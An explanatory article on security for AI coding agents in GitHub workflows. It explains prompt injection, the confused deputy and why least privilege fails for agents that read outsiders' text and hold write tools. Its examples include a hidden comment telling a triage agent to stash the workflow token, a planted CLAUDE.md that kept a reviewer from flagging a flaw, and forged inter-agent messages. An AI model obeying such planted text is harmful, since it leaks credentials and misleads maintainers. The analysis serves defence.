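# AI coding agents that read third-party text and hold write tools: why least privilege fails and what repairs it

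## Background: coding agents in review pipelines, and the rule of least privilege

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to read material from a software project and act on it. It may label a bug report, comment on a proposed change, run the project's tests or rewrite the code. Many projects now run such agents automatically. On a public project, much of what the agent reads comes from strangers, yet the agent holds permissions that the project would never give them. A stranger may be able to use those permissions by writing text that the agent acts on. The standard remedy in computer security is least privilege, the rule that each component gets only the permissions its task needs. For these agents, the rule limits the harm but does not remove the problem, because the task itself usually requires both reading strangers' text and writing to the project.

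The practice is already common on GitHub, the code-hosting site where most of the research on it has taken place. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub code search in September 2026 returned roughly 30,300 automation files that refer to Claude Code Action, Anthropic's ready-made component for running its coding agent. The same search returned about 2,200 files for OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 for Google's. These file counts are weak evidence of how many projects run an agent every day, and a file that mentions the component may not run it on text from strangers. *GitInject* itself refers to thousands of public repositories.

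### One pull request, from submission to review

A GitHub repository holds a project's files and their history. The maintainers are the people with the right to change it. On a typical public project, anyone else with an account can open an issue, which is a public post that reports a bug or asks for a feature, or propose a change to the code.

Suppose someone outside the project notices that its calendar library gets leap years wrong. She cannot edit the repository, so she makes a fork, a copy under her own GitHub account that she can change without the original project's permission. She corrects the code there and opens a pull request, which GitHub's *Pull requests documentation* describes as a way to propose, discuss and merge changes.

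Her pull request consists of a title, a description in her own words, and the changed files. All of it, including the code, code comments, and any documentation she adds, is third-party text, meaning text in an agent's input written by someone who has no right to change the repository. Some of it may be hidden from a maintainer. As Nakibly and Babo (2026) point out in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, GitHub never displays HTML comments on the rendered page, but they remain in the raw text, which most agents receive.

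In GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, opening the pull request is an event. An event can start a workflow, a sequence of jobs that the maintainers define in a file in the repository. Each job runs on a server called a runner and consists of steps. A step is either a script that the maintainers wrote or an action, a packaged piece of automation that many projects can reuse. Each run on GitHub's own servers gets a fresh virtual machine, so damage to that machine matters little. But changes to the repository, public comments and anything the job sends over the network remain after the machine is gone.

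A job needs credentials to change the repository. At the start of every job, GitHub creates a workflow token, GITHUB_TOKEN, that lets the job act only on the repository containing the workflow. A project may also store secrets, such as the API key for the AI model or the password for publishing a release. GitHub withholds stored secrets from a run that a fork's pull request starts through the ordinary trigger. Isbarov and colleagues note that a different trigger makes the secrets available, and that projects wanting fully automated review of outside contributions have a natural reason to choose it.

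In an older pipeline, fixed scripts would compile the leap-year fix, run the tests and report a pass or a failure. Such scripts have security holes, for instance when one of them pastes a pull request's title into a command line, but a request written in ordinary English in the description has no effect on them. In a project with AI review, one of the steps starts an agent instead. The runner fetches the proposed files, the workflow gives the agent its instructions together with the text of the pull request, and the agent reads the change. It may also run the tests. Then it posts a review comment for the maintainer, perhaps that the fix omits the rule for century years.

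### What an agent adds to a script

A language model takes its input as a single sequence of tokens, or short pieces of text, and the stretch it can take in at one time is its context window. For this job, the agent has only what is in that window: the maintainers' instructions, the contributor's description, the code, and the output of any command it has already run. Nakibly and Babo point out that instructions and data therefore arrive in the same stream, and the model has no reliable way to tell them apart. Providers do mark some input as coming from the operator and some as ordinary content, and Isbarov and colleagues observe that the leading models increasingly resist instructions in the ordinary content. But this resistance is a tendency in how the model behaves, which is weaker than the separation a conventional program can keep between its code and the file it is processing.

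*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a simplified version of a workflow from the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The workflow runs when someone opens an issue. Its prompt begins with an instruction to choose labels, continues with the issue's title and body, copied from the event, and ends by asking for the answer in a structured format. A second job then applies the chosen labels. The workflow handles the title and body as separate fields, but the model receives the whole prompt as one passage of English, in which the maintainers wrote the beginning and end and a stranger wrote the middle.

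The other addition is tools, which are operations that the software around the model makes available, such as reading a file or posting a comment. The model outputs a request for a tool with certain arguments, and the software carries it out and puts the result into the context window. The model continues from there, and the cycle repeats until it makes no more requests. The order of operations therefore depends on what the model has read so far, including the contributor's text, whereas in a script the maintainer sets the order in advance.

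A write tool is any capability that changes state or publishes something, such as commenting, labelling, approving, pushing code or running a shell command. Commenting is included because anyone can read a comment on a public project, so an agent can leak a password from the runner by posting it in one. A combined agent is one that both reads third-party text and holds a write tool, like the reviewer in the example.

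Much AI automation is simpler than this. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 actions from the AI category of GitHub's marketplace and from keyword searches. They classed 160 as agentic, meaning the model could take steps such as editing files or running commands. Another 572 used a language model in a more limited way, typically to return text, and 301 used none. They used a language model to sort the actions from their published descriptions, so the numbers are approximate. The more limited actions can still cause harm, because other code may act on the model's answer, as a script in the next job does in the labelling workflow.

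### Four kinds of agent

Nakibly and Babo sort the agents on GitHub by role, because what an agent reads and can do depends on its role. One category is named after continuous integration (CI), the practice of building and testing every change automatically.

| Kind | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | Newly opened issues | Label, classify and prioritise them; flag duplicates |
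| Review agent | Pull requests | Comment; in some projects approve or request changes |
| CI agent | Whatever its workflow supplies, such as changed code and logs | Run shell commands in the workflow's environment, which often includes tokens and secrets |
| Coding agent | Issues, pull requests and repository files | Write the change itself, as a cloud service or in a developer's editor |

An agent's permissions may be much wider than its role in the table suggests. Triage appears to be the least risky of the four roles, since someone can correct a wrong label with a click. But agents of all four kinds commonly hold a GitHub token, according to Nakibly and Babo, and any account can trigger the events that start many of them. The agent that looks for duplicate issues in the repository of Google's Gemini CLI, for example, has a tool for running shell commands. The categories also overlap, since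 a review agent with a shell is, for security purposes, a CI agent.

Unlike the rest, coding agents often have a developer present, at least at the start, to assign the issue or ask the question. The text can still come from a stranger, and the agent may fetch it on its own initiative, because agents increasingly connect to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface that lets them retrieve issues and comments as they work.

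### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that an AI model processes, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. Suppose the leap-year contributor ends her description by asking any automated reviewer to finish its comment with a pancake recipe. A human reviewer would ignore the request and a test script would not process it, but an agent might comply. The recipe is harmless, but a person with no rights over the repository has decided what the project's own account publishes. A request for an approval, or for the contents of a file on the runner, would use the same mechanism.

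In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person talking to the model, such as a customer who tells a shop's chatbot to disregard the shop's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves instructions in material that the model will later read on someone else's behalf. Isbarov and colleagues trace the direct form to work by Perez and Ribeiro in 2022, and the indirect form to Greshake and colleagues, who demonstrated it in 2023 against Bing Chat and code-completion services. The pancake request is indirect because the project runs the agent and the contributor only writes text where the agent will look. The distinction is less clear when a project lets anyone summon its agent with a comment, since the outsider is then speaking to the model more or less directly. In either case, the outsider is using permissions that belong to the maintainers.

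### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Security engineers bring two ideas to this situation, both older than language models. The classic statement of least privilege is in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Nobody knew then, or knows now, how to build a large system without flaws, so the paper offers eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. The sixth is that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The paper's example is the military need-to-know rule, under which even an officer with a high clearance sees only the documents their duties require.

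Saltzer and Schroeder give two reasons for least privilege. It limits the damage that an accident or error can do, and it reduces the number of privileged programs that might interact, which leaves fewer to audit when someone suspects misuse. Under this principle, a review agent should be able to read the repository and post comments, but not push code or access the key for publishing releases. Saltzer and Schroeder regarded their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a closer look.

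The term "confused deputy" comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler there and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and stored them in (SYSX)STAT, a file in its own directory. To make this possible, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory, including the company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the license, and the billing information was lost.

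Hardy traces the problem to the compiler, which "runs with authority stemming from two sources", the customer who invokes it and the company that licensed it, and has no way to keep the two apart. He does not blame the code that wrote the debugging output, because that code was correct until the compiler acquired the license. He also finds no filter that works. Rejecting every file name in SYSX would block customers with a legitimate reason to write there, and rejecting only the name of the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed.

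Hardy's favoured repair was to use capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to a particular object. The compiler would hold one ticket for the statistics file and receive another from the customer for the debugging output. Each ticket identifies a file and authorises writing to it, so a customer with no right to the billing records would have no ticket for them to give the compiler. Narrowing the compiler's license to the statistics file would have protected only the billing records. A customer could still have named the statistics file for the debugging output, and Hardy reminds anyone who tries to do without capabilities that this file needs protection too.

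Nakibly and Babo describe GitHub issues and pull requests as a confused-deputy setting because anyone with an account can write them and the maintainers' own agents read them. The reviewer of the leap-year fix gets its authority from the workflow and some of its direction from the contributor. This case differs from the compiler's in one respect. Tymshare's customer supplied a file name where the compiler expected one, and Hardy's solution was to pass the customer's authority along with the name. A pull request description has no such dedicated field. Any sentence in it might work as an instruction, and nothing attached to the sentence identifies whose authority is behind it.

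## Why combining reading and writing defeats least privilege

The argument that narrow permissions cannot stop a contributor from borrowing a combined agent's authority has three premises:

1. The agent must read third-party text to do its task.
2. The model inside it cannot reliably separate instructions from data.
3. The agent must hold write tools to do its task.

If all three premises are true, whoever writes the text can sometimes control how the agent uses its tools. None of the premises requires the agent to have a permission it doesn't need, so an agent can comply fully with least privilege and still follow a stranger's instructions.

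The first and third premises follow from the agent's job. A triage agent has to read issues to sort them, and it saves the maintainers little work unless its answer changes something. A project can give up either premise, for instance by running the agent only on its maintainers' text, but it then loses the service it wanted for outside contributions. Most of the disagreement is about the second premise.

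### Can a model separate instructions from data?

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* on the agency's blog in December 2025. He writes that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, because they only predict the next token. Researchers are trying to detect injections, to train models to prioritize instructions over anything in the data that looks like one, and to mark which parts of the input are data. In David C's view, all of these try to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever stop prompt injection completely, and he calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that a language model cannot be repaired the way a classical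 confused deputy such as Hardy's compiler can, so designers can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does.

Companies that build agents admit much of this, even though doing so is against their commercial interest. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all large language models. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams on the web, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also called deterministic guarantees, meaning protections that work every time, "challenging". Later joint guidance from the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, summarised by Mondaq, lists susceptibility to prompt injection among the weaknesses that agents inherit from their models, and recommends agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive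 tasks.

These are judgements about how models work, and none of them includes a failure rate. They support the premise as worded, with "reliably", but not the stronger claim that models usually obey strangers. The argument doesn't need the stronger claim, because an attacker who can keep trying can succeed even if the model obeys only occasionally.

### The authority open to a stranger

A little notation makes the conclusion more exact. Let S(a) be the set of sources that an agent *a* reads, such as issues, pull requests or web pages, and let W(a) be the set of its write tools. Let R(p) be the rights that a person *p* already has. If *p* can write to a source *s*, the authority open to *p* through that source is

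**R(p) ∪ ⋃ W(a), over every agent *a* for which *s* is in S(a)**

A person's effective authority is their own rights plus the write tools of every agent that reads any source that person can write to.

W(a) has to include writes that later jobs make using the model's output, as well as the tools the model calls directly. In the Codex labelling workflow, a later job applies the labels. Wang and colleagues call this pattern prompt-to-script, and they call it prompt-to-agent when the agent acts by itself. In both cases, a stranger who influences the model's choice influences the labels. If a coding agent reads a triage agent's comments, a stranger who can direct those comments may also reach the coding agent's tools, so the calculation has to be repeated along the chain of agents until it adds nothing new.

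Third-party text can influence how an agent uses a write tool only if the agent still has the tool after the text enters its context window. For example, if an agent posts a fixed greeting, loses access to the posting tool and then reads an issue, the issue's author cannot influence how the agent uses that tool.

The formula gives the most that a stranger could reach, but it does not estimate how likely any attempt is to work. David C also recommends taking a worst-case view, in which the possible impact of an injection is whatever would happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

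An auditor normally checks each agent separately, comparing W(a) with the agent's task and removing whatever the task does not need. Suppose a project runs three agents on new issues. One labels them, another closes duplicates, and a third drafts a fix and pushes it to a separate branch. Each has exactly the tools it needs, so each passes the audit. But the potential authority of anyone who can open an issue is the union of all three agents' write tools, which covers labelling, closing and pushing to a branch. The maintainers never granted that combination to anyone outside the project, and the audit does not show it because it has entries only for agents. Adding a fourth agent increases every stranger's potential authority, even though nobody has changed a stranger's permissions.

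Official warnings often concern excessive access. Later NCSC guidance on agents, as described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, warns against overly broad access to external systems, data and tools. This is sound advice, since every tool an auditor removes from W(a) also leaves the union, but it gives no reason to change the three agents above, because none of them has excessive access.

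OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) comes closer to calculating the union. It distinguishes having a valid credential from having authority for a particular action. It tells security teams to trace the path from low-trust text to a consequential effect, then find the independent boundary that limits the effect. Course slides from UT Austin teach a similar method, in which every attack pairs an untrusted source, such as an email or a pull request, with a dangerous "sink", such as a shell or GitHub itself. An auditor who follows the text to the tools in this way may notice what the stranger gained.

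### A triage bot with minimal permissions

Suppose the calendar project from the leap-year example sets up a bot for new issues. The bot has three tools, for reading an issue, applying one of the project's existing labels and posting a comment. The maintainers have considered removing each tool and found that the bot needs all three. It has to read issues to sort them, apply labels to record its decisions, and post comments to ask reporters which version of the library they were using. The bot has no shell, no stored secrets and no permission to change code.

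The stranger in this example is the attacker in Wang and colleagues' threat model, who can use the project's public channels but cannot modify workflow files, repository settings, protected branches or secrets.

| Action | Without the bot | Through the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Open an issue, or comment under their own name | Yes | No change |
| Label their own issue | No | Yes |
| Label someone else's issue | No | Yes, if the labelling tool accepts any issue number |
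| Comment under the project's account | No | Yes |
| Push code, or approve and merge a pull request | No | No |
| Read stored secrets | No | No |

Maintainers use labels to decide what to read first. A stranger who can choose the labels could move a trivial complaint to the top of the queue. If the tool can also label other people's issues, the stranger could mark a genuine security report as a duplicate and leave it unread for a week, a delay that correcting the label later would not undo.

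Being able to comment as the project is probably more useful to the stranger. The stranger could already post a comment recommending a download as the fix for the leap-year bug, but readers would see an unfamiliar account name beside it. When the bot posts the same recommendation, it comes from the project, so a user with a broken calendar has good reason to trust it. Deleting the comment doesn't recall the notification emails GitHub has already sent.

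The maintainers could shrink this gain further by limiting the labelling tool to the issue that started the run and replacing free comments with a few fixed messages. The stranger would still influence the label, because the bot's entire task is to choose a label based on the stranger's text. Some of that influence requires no injection, since a reporter who exaggerates a bug may get an urgent label from a human triager too. An injection could also produce a label that has nothing to do with the bug described, or a comment that no triager would have written.

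### How this differs from script injection

Fixed scripts can also give a stranger control, but the attacker has to be much more precise. When a script pastes an issue's title into a command line, the shell (the program that interprets commands) parses the result as code. The attacker has to write a title that closes off the surrounding text and continues as a valid command. One wrong character usually makes the attack fail with an error message.

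The same strictness makes a complete repair possible. The maintainers can pass the title to the script as a separate value, which the shell never parses as code. Parameterised queries do the same for databases by keeping a user's input apart from the command. David C explains that the database engine can then never interpret the input as an instruction, whatever it contains. Attacks that get a database to run input as a command, called SQL injection, date from the 1990s and peaked around 2010. He says they are now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

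A stranger attacking an agent needs only wording that changes what the model does next, not correct syntax. Wang and colleagues describe this as the difference between syntactic control over an interpreter and semantic influence over an agent. Passing the issue's body as a separate value doesn't protect the agent, because the model has to read the value to label the issue. A filter for suspicious phrases is little better, and David C advises against relying on one because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

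Successful attacks may not look suspicious. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering (manipulating people with plausible stories) more than simple orders to override earlier instructions. For example, an issue might claim that a maintainer has already agreed on its priority and that only the label is missing. The claim is in ordinary English and could be true, so neither a parser nor a human could tell from the text alone whether it is.

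Maintainers still have one advantage from the older problem, which is that the path from an issue's text to an agent's prompt is often visible in the workflow file. A program can find that path without knowing how an attack will be worded. Wang and colleagues used this idea to build a detector that finds places where a stranger could reach an agent, which an ordinary permission audit doesn't check.

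### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two popular rules of thumb also concern combinations of abilities, and they would treat the triage bot differently. The earlier one is the developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker's text can make it fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. Willison (2025) says in *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that the outward channel is generally the easiest to remove. This is harder for a review agent on a public project, because its outward channel is the review comments it is there to write.

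A prompt injection attack does not need all three parts of the trifecta. The triage bot has no private data, yet a stranger can still direct its labels and comments. Isbarov and colleagues, who apply the trifecta to build pipelines, are therefore too broad in calling it the precondition for these attacks. Willison himself treats the trifecta as a model of data theft only. In a November 2025 entry in *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) says that agents with tools face other, nastier risks that the trifecta does not cover.

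The table below separates harms that require the agent to have access to something secret from harms that require only a write tool.

| Harm | Write tool involved | Must the agent have access to a secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing an API key or password | Commenting, or any outward connection | Yes |
| Copying private code into a public place | Commenting or opening a pull request | Yes |
| Burying a bug report | Labelling or closing | No |
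| Making a false announcement in the project's name | Commenting | No |
| Passing a flawed change through review | Approving | No |
| Changing the project's code | Pushing | No |

The workflow token authorises the last four, but the stranger doesn't have to learn this secret to exploit them. The software around the model uses the token on the agent's behalf whenever the agent calls the tool, just as the Tymshare compiler used its license for the customer. Keeping the token out of the model's context window therefore prevents its theft but not its misuse. An agent with a shell may also be able to find a secret on the runner, even if it starts with none in its context.

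Meta's rule, published in October 2025, extends the trifecta to cover changes as well as theft. It has a precedent in a 2019 guideline for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, which Willison quotes in his notes. Chromium's programmers may combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's Agents Rule of Two allows an agent no more than two of these properties in a session:

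- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must not run autonomously. It requires supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Meta illustrates the choice with an imaginary email assistant that receives a spam message containing instructions to collect private messages from the inbox and forward them. The designers can prevent this by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A, or by running it in a test environment with no sensitive data, which removes B. They can also restrict C by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a human has checked the draft. Under the rule, an agent can also change configuration during a session. For example, it may browse the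 web first, then open internal systems after outside communication is switched off.

Willison welcomed the rule but soon objected to Meta's original diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe", including A with C. He pointed out that an agent with untrustworthy input and the ability to change state can do harm even without access to sensitive data. This is the triage bot's situation. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, including ones that hold no private data. An agent without B may change things freely, he explained, but not in "any systems that matter" for its user's security. Meta then changed the label on the pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

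Ayzenberg's reply successfully defends the Rule of Two but doesn't settle whether the triage bot needs supervision. If a public issue tracker counts as a sensitive system, the bot has all three properties and needs supervision; otherwise it has only two and may run alone. The maintainers have to decide whether the tracker counts, and the answer probably depends on how many people act on the bot's comments. Meta states that the rule does not protect against lower-consequence results such as misinformation in an agent's response, and it presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege rather than a substitute. The rule is a good first check for maintainers who worry most about a stolen publishing key. The authority formula is more useful for the bot because it lists what each stranger could do, so the maintainers can judge whether that is acceptable.

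### Objections

The second premise would be false if models reliably refused these attacks. Models have improved at this, but some attacks got through even in a fairly favourable test. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) found that GPT-5-mini with no added defences followed 2.83% of 22,899 attacks that earlier contestants had written against older models. A determined attacker would adapt to the model being attacked. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which Willison summarises, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues let attackers revise their attempts against 12 published defences. The attackers broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most had reported success rates near zero. The exact rates may not carry over, because some of the defences were against jailbreaking, in which users try to get forbidden answers from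 a model, and all of them predate the models of 2026.

An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. When an agent starts whenever anyone opens an issue, an attacker can make those attempts with little effort, though a maintainer may notice a hundred strange issues. Better refusal makes a stranger less likely to get to use W(a), but it doesn't change what W(a) contains. A low enough probability may be all the protection a project needs for a bot that only applies labels, but it is poor protection for an agent that can publish a release. David C advises that systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use of language models altogether.

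Human maintainers and coding agents both read strangers' text while holding write permission, but they may respond differently to a decision outside their task. Maintainers merge bad changes and fall for scams, yet nobody concludes that least privilege has failed for people. OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with scams suggests judging agents the same way, though The Decoder calls the comparison misleading. OpenAI's guide for enterprises illustrates the difference with a subscription that is about to lapse. An employee processing invoices recognises the renewal as a new commitment and refers it to someone else. Conventional software stops because its rules don't cover the case. An agent may infer that renewing the subscription serves its task, and try to pay. This is an illustration rather than an experiment, and a careless employee might pay too.

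Other differences don't depend on the employee being wise. A stranger can start the bot at any hour, whereas a maintainer chooses when to read an issue. A maintainer who was fooled last week remembers it, but a new run of the bot normally starts with no record of the last one. Many projects also run the same model, so wording that fools it in one repository may work in others. Willison adds that an AI system can't be held accountable, which removes one of the reasons people have for being careful with permissions they borrow. Still, organisations don't rely on an employee's judgement alone when strangers ask for money. They often require a second signature, and they could require one for an agent's comments or approvals too.

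Another objection is that least privilege is sound but projects misapply it. David C reports a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a language model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent's least trusted input limits its permissions, whatever its task. In the notation above, W(a) must lie within R(p) for every person *p* who can write to any source in S(a). The union then adds nothing to the stranger's existing permissions, so the gap closes completely.

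This is right, but it rules out the triage bot's job. A stranger has no right to label issues, so a bot that reads a stranger's issue may not label it. The task sets a minimum for W(a) and the input sets a lower maximum, so no choice of permissions satisfies both. Whether to call this a defeat of least privilege or a misapplication is partly a question of terminology. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule measures a program's privileges by its job alone, without considering who can influence the program as it works. Adding that condition improves the rule, but the bot's job, as the maintainers designed it, then violates the rule.

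The maintainers then have to change the design. They can stop the agent from reading outsiders' text, require an independent decision before the agent acts on that text with the tool, or split the job between agents. Cheng and Tsao favour splitting it, so that the agent that processes untrusted content does not hold the dangerous tools. Their examples of dangerous tools are ones that send, post, execute and delete, so even the triage bot's comment tool would have to go to a different agent.

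## How third-party text and write permission meet in one workflow run

Maintainers rarely intend to give strangers influence over a write tool. The workflow file usually brings in third-party text on one line and sets permissions on another, and defaults not shown in the file supply some of the text and some of the permissions. Maintainers have to find these sources before they can redesign the combined agent.

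### Event fields pasted into the prompt

When an event starts a workflow, GitHub gives the run a structured record of the event, which for a new issue includes the title and body. A maintainer can copy any field into the agent's prompt by naming it in the workflow file, as in the Codex labelling workflow. According to Wang and colleagues, outsiders may control the titles and bodies of issues and pull requests, comments, reviews and discussion posts, and less obvious fields such as branch names and commit messages. A workflow can also use a single expression to copy the entire record into the prompt, including any fields outsiders control.

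Passing a field as a separate value, the standard repair for script injection, does not protect the prompt. *PromptPwnd*, Daelman's report for the security company Aikido, describes a triage workflow for Google's Gemini CLI that copied each issue's title and body into environment variables, then inserted both variables into the prompt.

### Text the agent fetches itself

An agent can also collect text with its own tools. A review agent may request the diff (a listing of the changed lines), open the changed files, read earlier comments or follow a link. A CI agent that repairs failed builds may read the build log, where a contributor can insert any message by having a test print it. Little of this is visible in the workflow file, because the model chooses what to read during the run.

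Wang and colleagues still advise public projects to let the agent fetch an issue instead of pasting it into the prompt. In their safer pattern, the workflow passes only the issue's number, and the agent retrieves the text with a narrowly limited command. The prompt then contains only the maintainers' words and that number, so an outsider can't insert instructions into it. The issue text arrives later as a tool result, and a model trained to treat tool results as data may be less likely to follow instructions in it than if the same text were in the prompt.

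But the agent still combines third-party text with write permission. In the authority formula, S(a) contains the issue whether the workflow pastes it or the agent fetches it, and W(a) is the same in both cases. Daelman tested Claude Code Action with a setting that lets people without write access start it, and could almost always leak a privileged workflow token, even when Claude had fetched the text itself. Daelman does not give the number of attempts. Isbarov and colleagues later tried to extract the token through an issue, using Anthropic's triage workflow with the same setting, and failed with all three Claude models they tested. The risk may have fallen for this agent, but nothing suggests that fetching the text was the reason.

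Fetching can also make a workflow harder to audit. Wang and colleagues' detector traces event fields that an outsider controls to the prompt. An issue number is not one of those fields, so the detector would probably report nothing, even though the agent fetches and reads the same text. The event record holds the issue as it stood when the event occurred, but a fetched copy is current, so an outsider could also change what the agent reads after a maintainer has looked at the issue.

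### Text that people do not see

The agent usually receives the raw text, however it arrives, including HTML comments that GitHub's pages don't display. Outsiders can also hide text in invisible Unicode characters, or in a mathematical formula coloured to match the page. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments and found hidden text in 3.4% of them, even after discarding the markers that common tools leave behind. Most of it was harmless, such as notes to human editors or passages that someone had commented out, so hidden text is not suspicious in itself.

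In July 2026, someone opened an issue in the Gemini CLI repository that looked like a bug report about API keys containing special characters. In a comment visible only in the raw text, they addressed the project's duplicate-finding agent by name and claimed that it was in a maintenance mode. They asked it to use its shell to store an encoded copy of the workflow token where later steps could pick it up, under a name resembling the agent's normal output. A maintainer who read the rendered page carefully before letting the agent run would have seen nothing wrong.

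Some projects deliberately use hidden comments to pass work and instructions between their own agents. Nakibly and Babo found that these messages made up two thirds of the hidden text addressed to AI in issues, pull requests and comments. Anyone who can comment can imitate them, and an agent that takes instructions this way has little basis for rejecting a fake. In ten projects, the messages recorded approvals or bypassed checks.

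### Instruction files from the contributor's branch

Coding agents look for instruction files in the repository they are working on, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, AGENTS.md for Codex and GEMINI.md for Gemini CLI. Maintainers use these files to record conventions, for instance how to run the tests. Isbarov and colleagues report that each tool loads its file before processing the pull request. Gemini CLI treats GEMINI.md as trusted project memory, and Codex searches the directory tree for AGENTS.md. Anthropic's action includes an instruction for the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md.

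The agent reads its instruction file from whichever copy of the repository is on the runner. When an ordinary pull request event starts the run, the checkout step downloads a merge commit, which is a temporary combination of the project's code and the contributor's changes. If the contributor has added or edited an instruction file, the agent loads that version. This is called configuration-file injection, because an outsider has written part of the operator's instructions without anyone merging the change.

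The software around the model treats such an instruction file as guidance from the people who run the agent, so the file arrives with more trust than a pull request description. The description is treated as material for the task, and leading models increasingly resist instructions they find there. Isbarov and colleagues attribute the weakness to the software, which assigns the file this higher trust before the review begins. The model then cannot tell an outsider's file from one the owners wrote. When they moved the same instruction from the description to the file, it often succeeded where it had failed before, though the newest Claude and GPT models they tested resisted it in both places.

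The trust is also hard to withdraw because, as Isbarov and colleagues argue, a project's real conventions have to reach the agent through a channel it cannot disregard.

An attacker can exploit this trust without a shell or a stolen credential if the project relies on the agent's review. In one test, a pull request added a web security module that compared secret values in an unsafe way, along with a CLAUDE.md file. The file said that another team reviewed comparisons in security code, so the reviewer should not flag them. Claude called the comparison appropriate and mentioned only unrelated problems. Without the file, Claude reported the flaw.

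Earlier attacks on coding assistants used rule files that a developer had already adopted, often from a public collection, and the developer was present when the assistant read them. Here the file arrives with the change under review, and nobody is watching. Isbarov and colleagues reproduced two of their attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face, so the mechanism is not limited to GitHub. It may not be limited to Markdown files either, since Gemini CLI also loads custom commands from files in the repository, and Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues did not test either of these features, but the set of files that could carry an attack grows as providers add features.

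### What the workflow token and the tools allow

Most of the agent's authority over the repository comes from the workflow token. Maintainers set its scope by category in the workflow file, for example read access to code and write access to issues. If the file sets no scope, a default applies. GitHub changed that default to read-only in 2023, and Sonar, a company that makes code-analysis software, advises special care with organisations and repositories created before then. Older projects may still give their agents write access by default.

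The permission categories are broad, so write access to issues covers labelling, commenting on, closing and rewriting any issue in the repository. The calendar project's triage bot therefore runs with a token that can do much more than label and comment. The bot's tool list, not its token, prevents the model from closing other people's bug reports.

If an agent has unrestricted shell access, the rest of its tool list does little to limit what it can do. It can run GitHub's command-line program with the token, read any file available to the job, edit the working copy, and contact outside servers if the network rules allow it. W(a) then includes everything the token and the runner permit.

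A restricted shell may also allow more than the maintainers expect. The Gemini CLI triage agent that Daelman examined could run only four commands, which printed text or viewed, edited and commented on issues. The workflow job that ran the agent also held the model's API key, a Google Cloud access token and a workflow token with write access. Because a shell can replace the name of a stored value with the value itself, the agent could write a credential into an issue without any tool designed for reading credentials. Daelman demonstrated this on a private copy with test credentials, and Google has since fixed the workflow.

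### Which events bring secrets

Building a stranger's pull request runs the stranger's code. GitHub Security Lab explains that an attacker could put malicious code in a new test or in a script that runs when a package is installed. GitHub therefore sets a run's privileges according to the event that started it. The table shows the main differences for a public repository.

| Event | Who can cause it | Where the workflow file comes from | Token and stored secrets |
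|---|---|---|---|
| pull_request, from a fork | Anyone | The pull request's merge commit | Read-only token, no stored secrets |
| pull_request_target | Anyone | The project's default branch | Token can have write access; secrets available |
| issues and issue_comment | Anyone | The project's default branch | Token can have write access; secrets available |
| push | People with write access | The pushed commit | Token can have write access; secrets available |

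An AI reviewer can do little in a fork's pull_request run, which by default gets no secrets or write access. The reviewer needs an API key, normally stored as a secret, to call the model, and it needs write access to post its review. RunsOn, a vendor of runners for GitHub Actions, notes that pull requests from a branch inside the repository normally get the usual token and secrets. Administrators of private repositories can also give fork runs write access and secrets.

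Isbarov and colleagues tested the Claude and Codex reviewers under pull_request and assumed an attacker who works from a fork. Under GitHub's documented rules, that attacker's run would have neither a stored API key nor permission to comment. Their results for these two reviewers show what planted text can do once a reviewer has a key and a way to publish, but not that an attacker can create those conditions from a fork of an ordinary public project.

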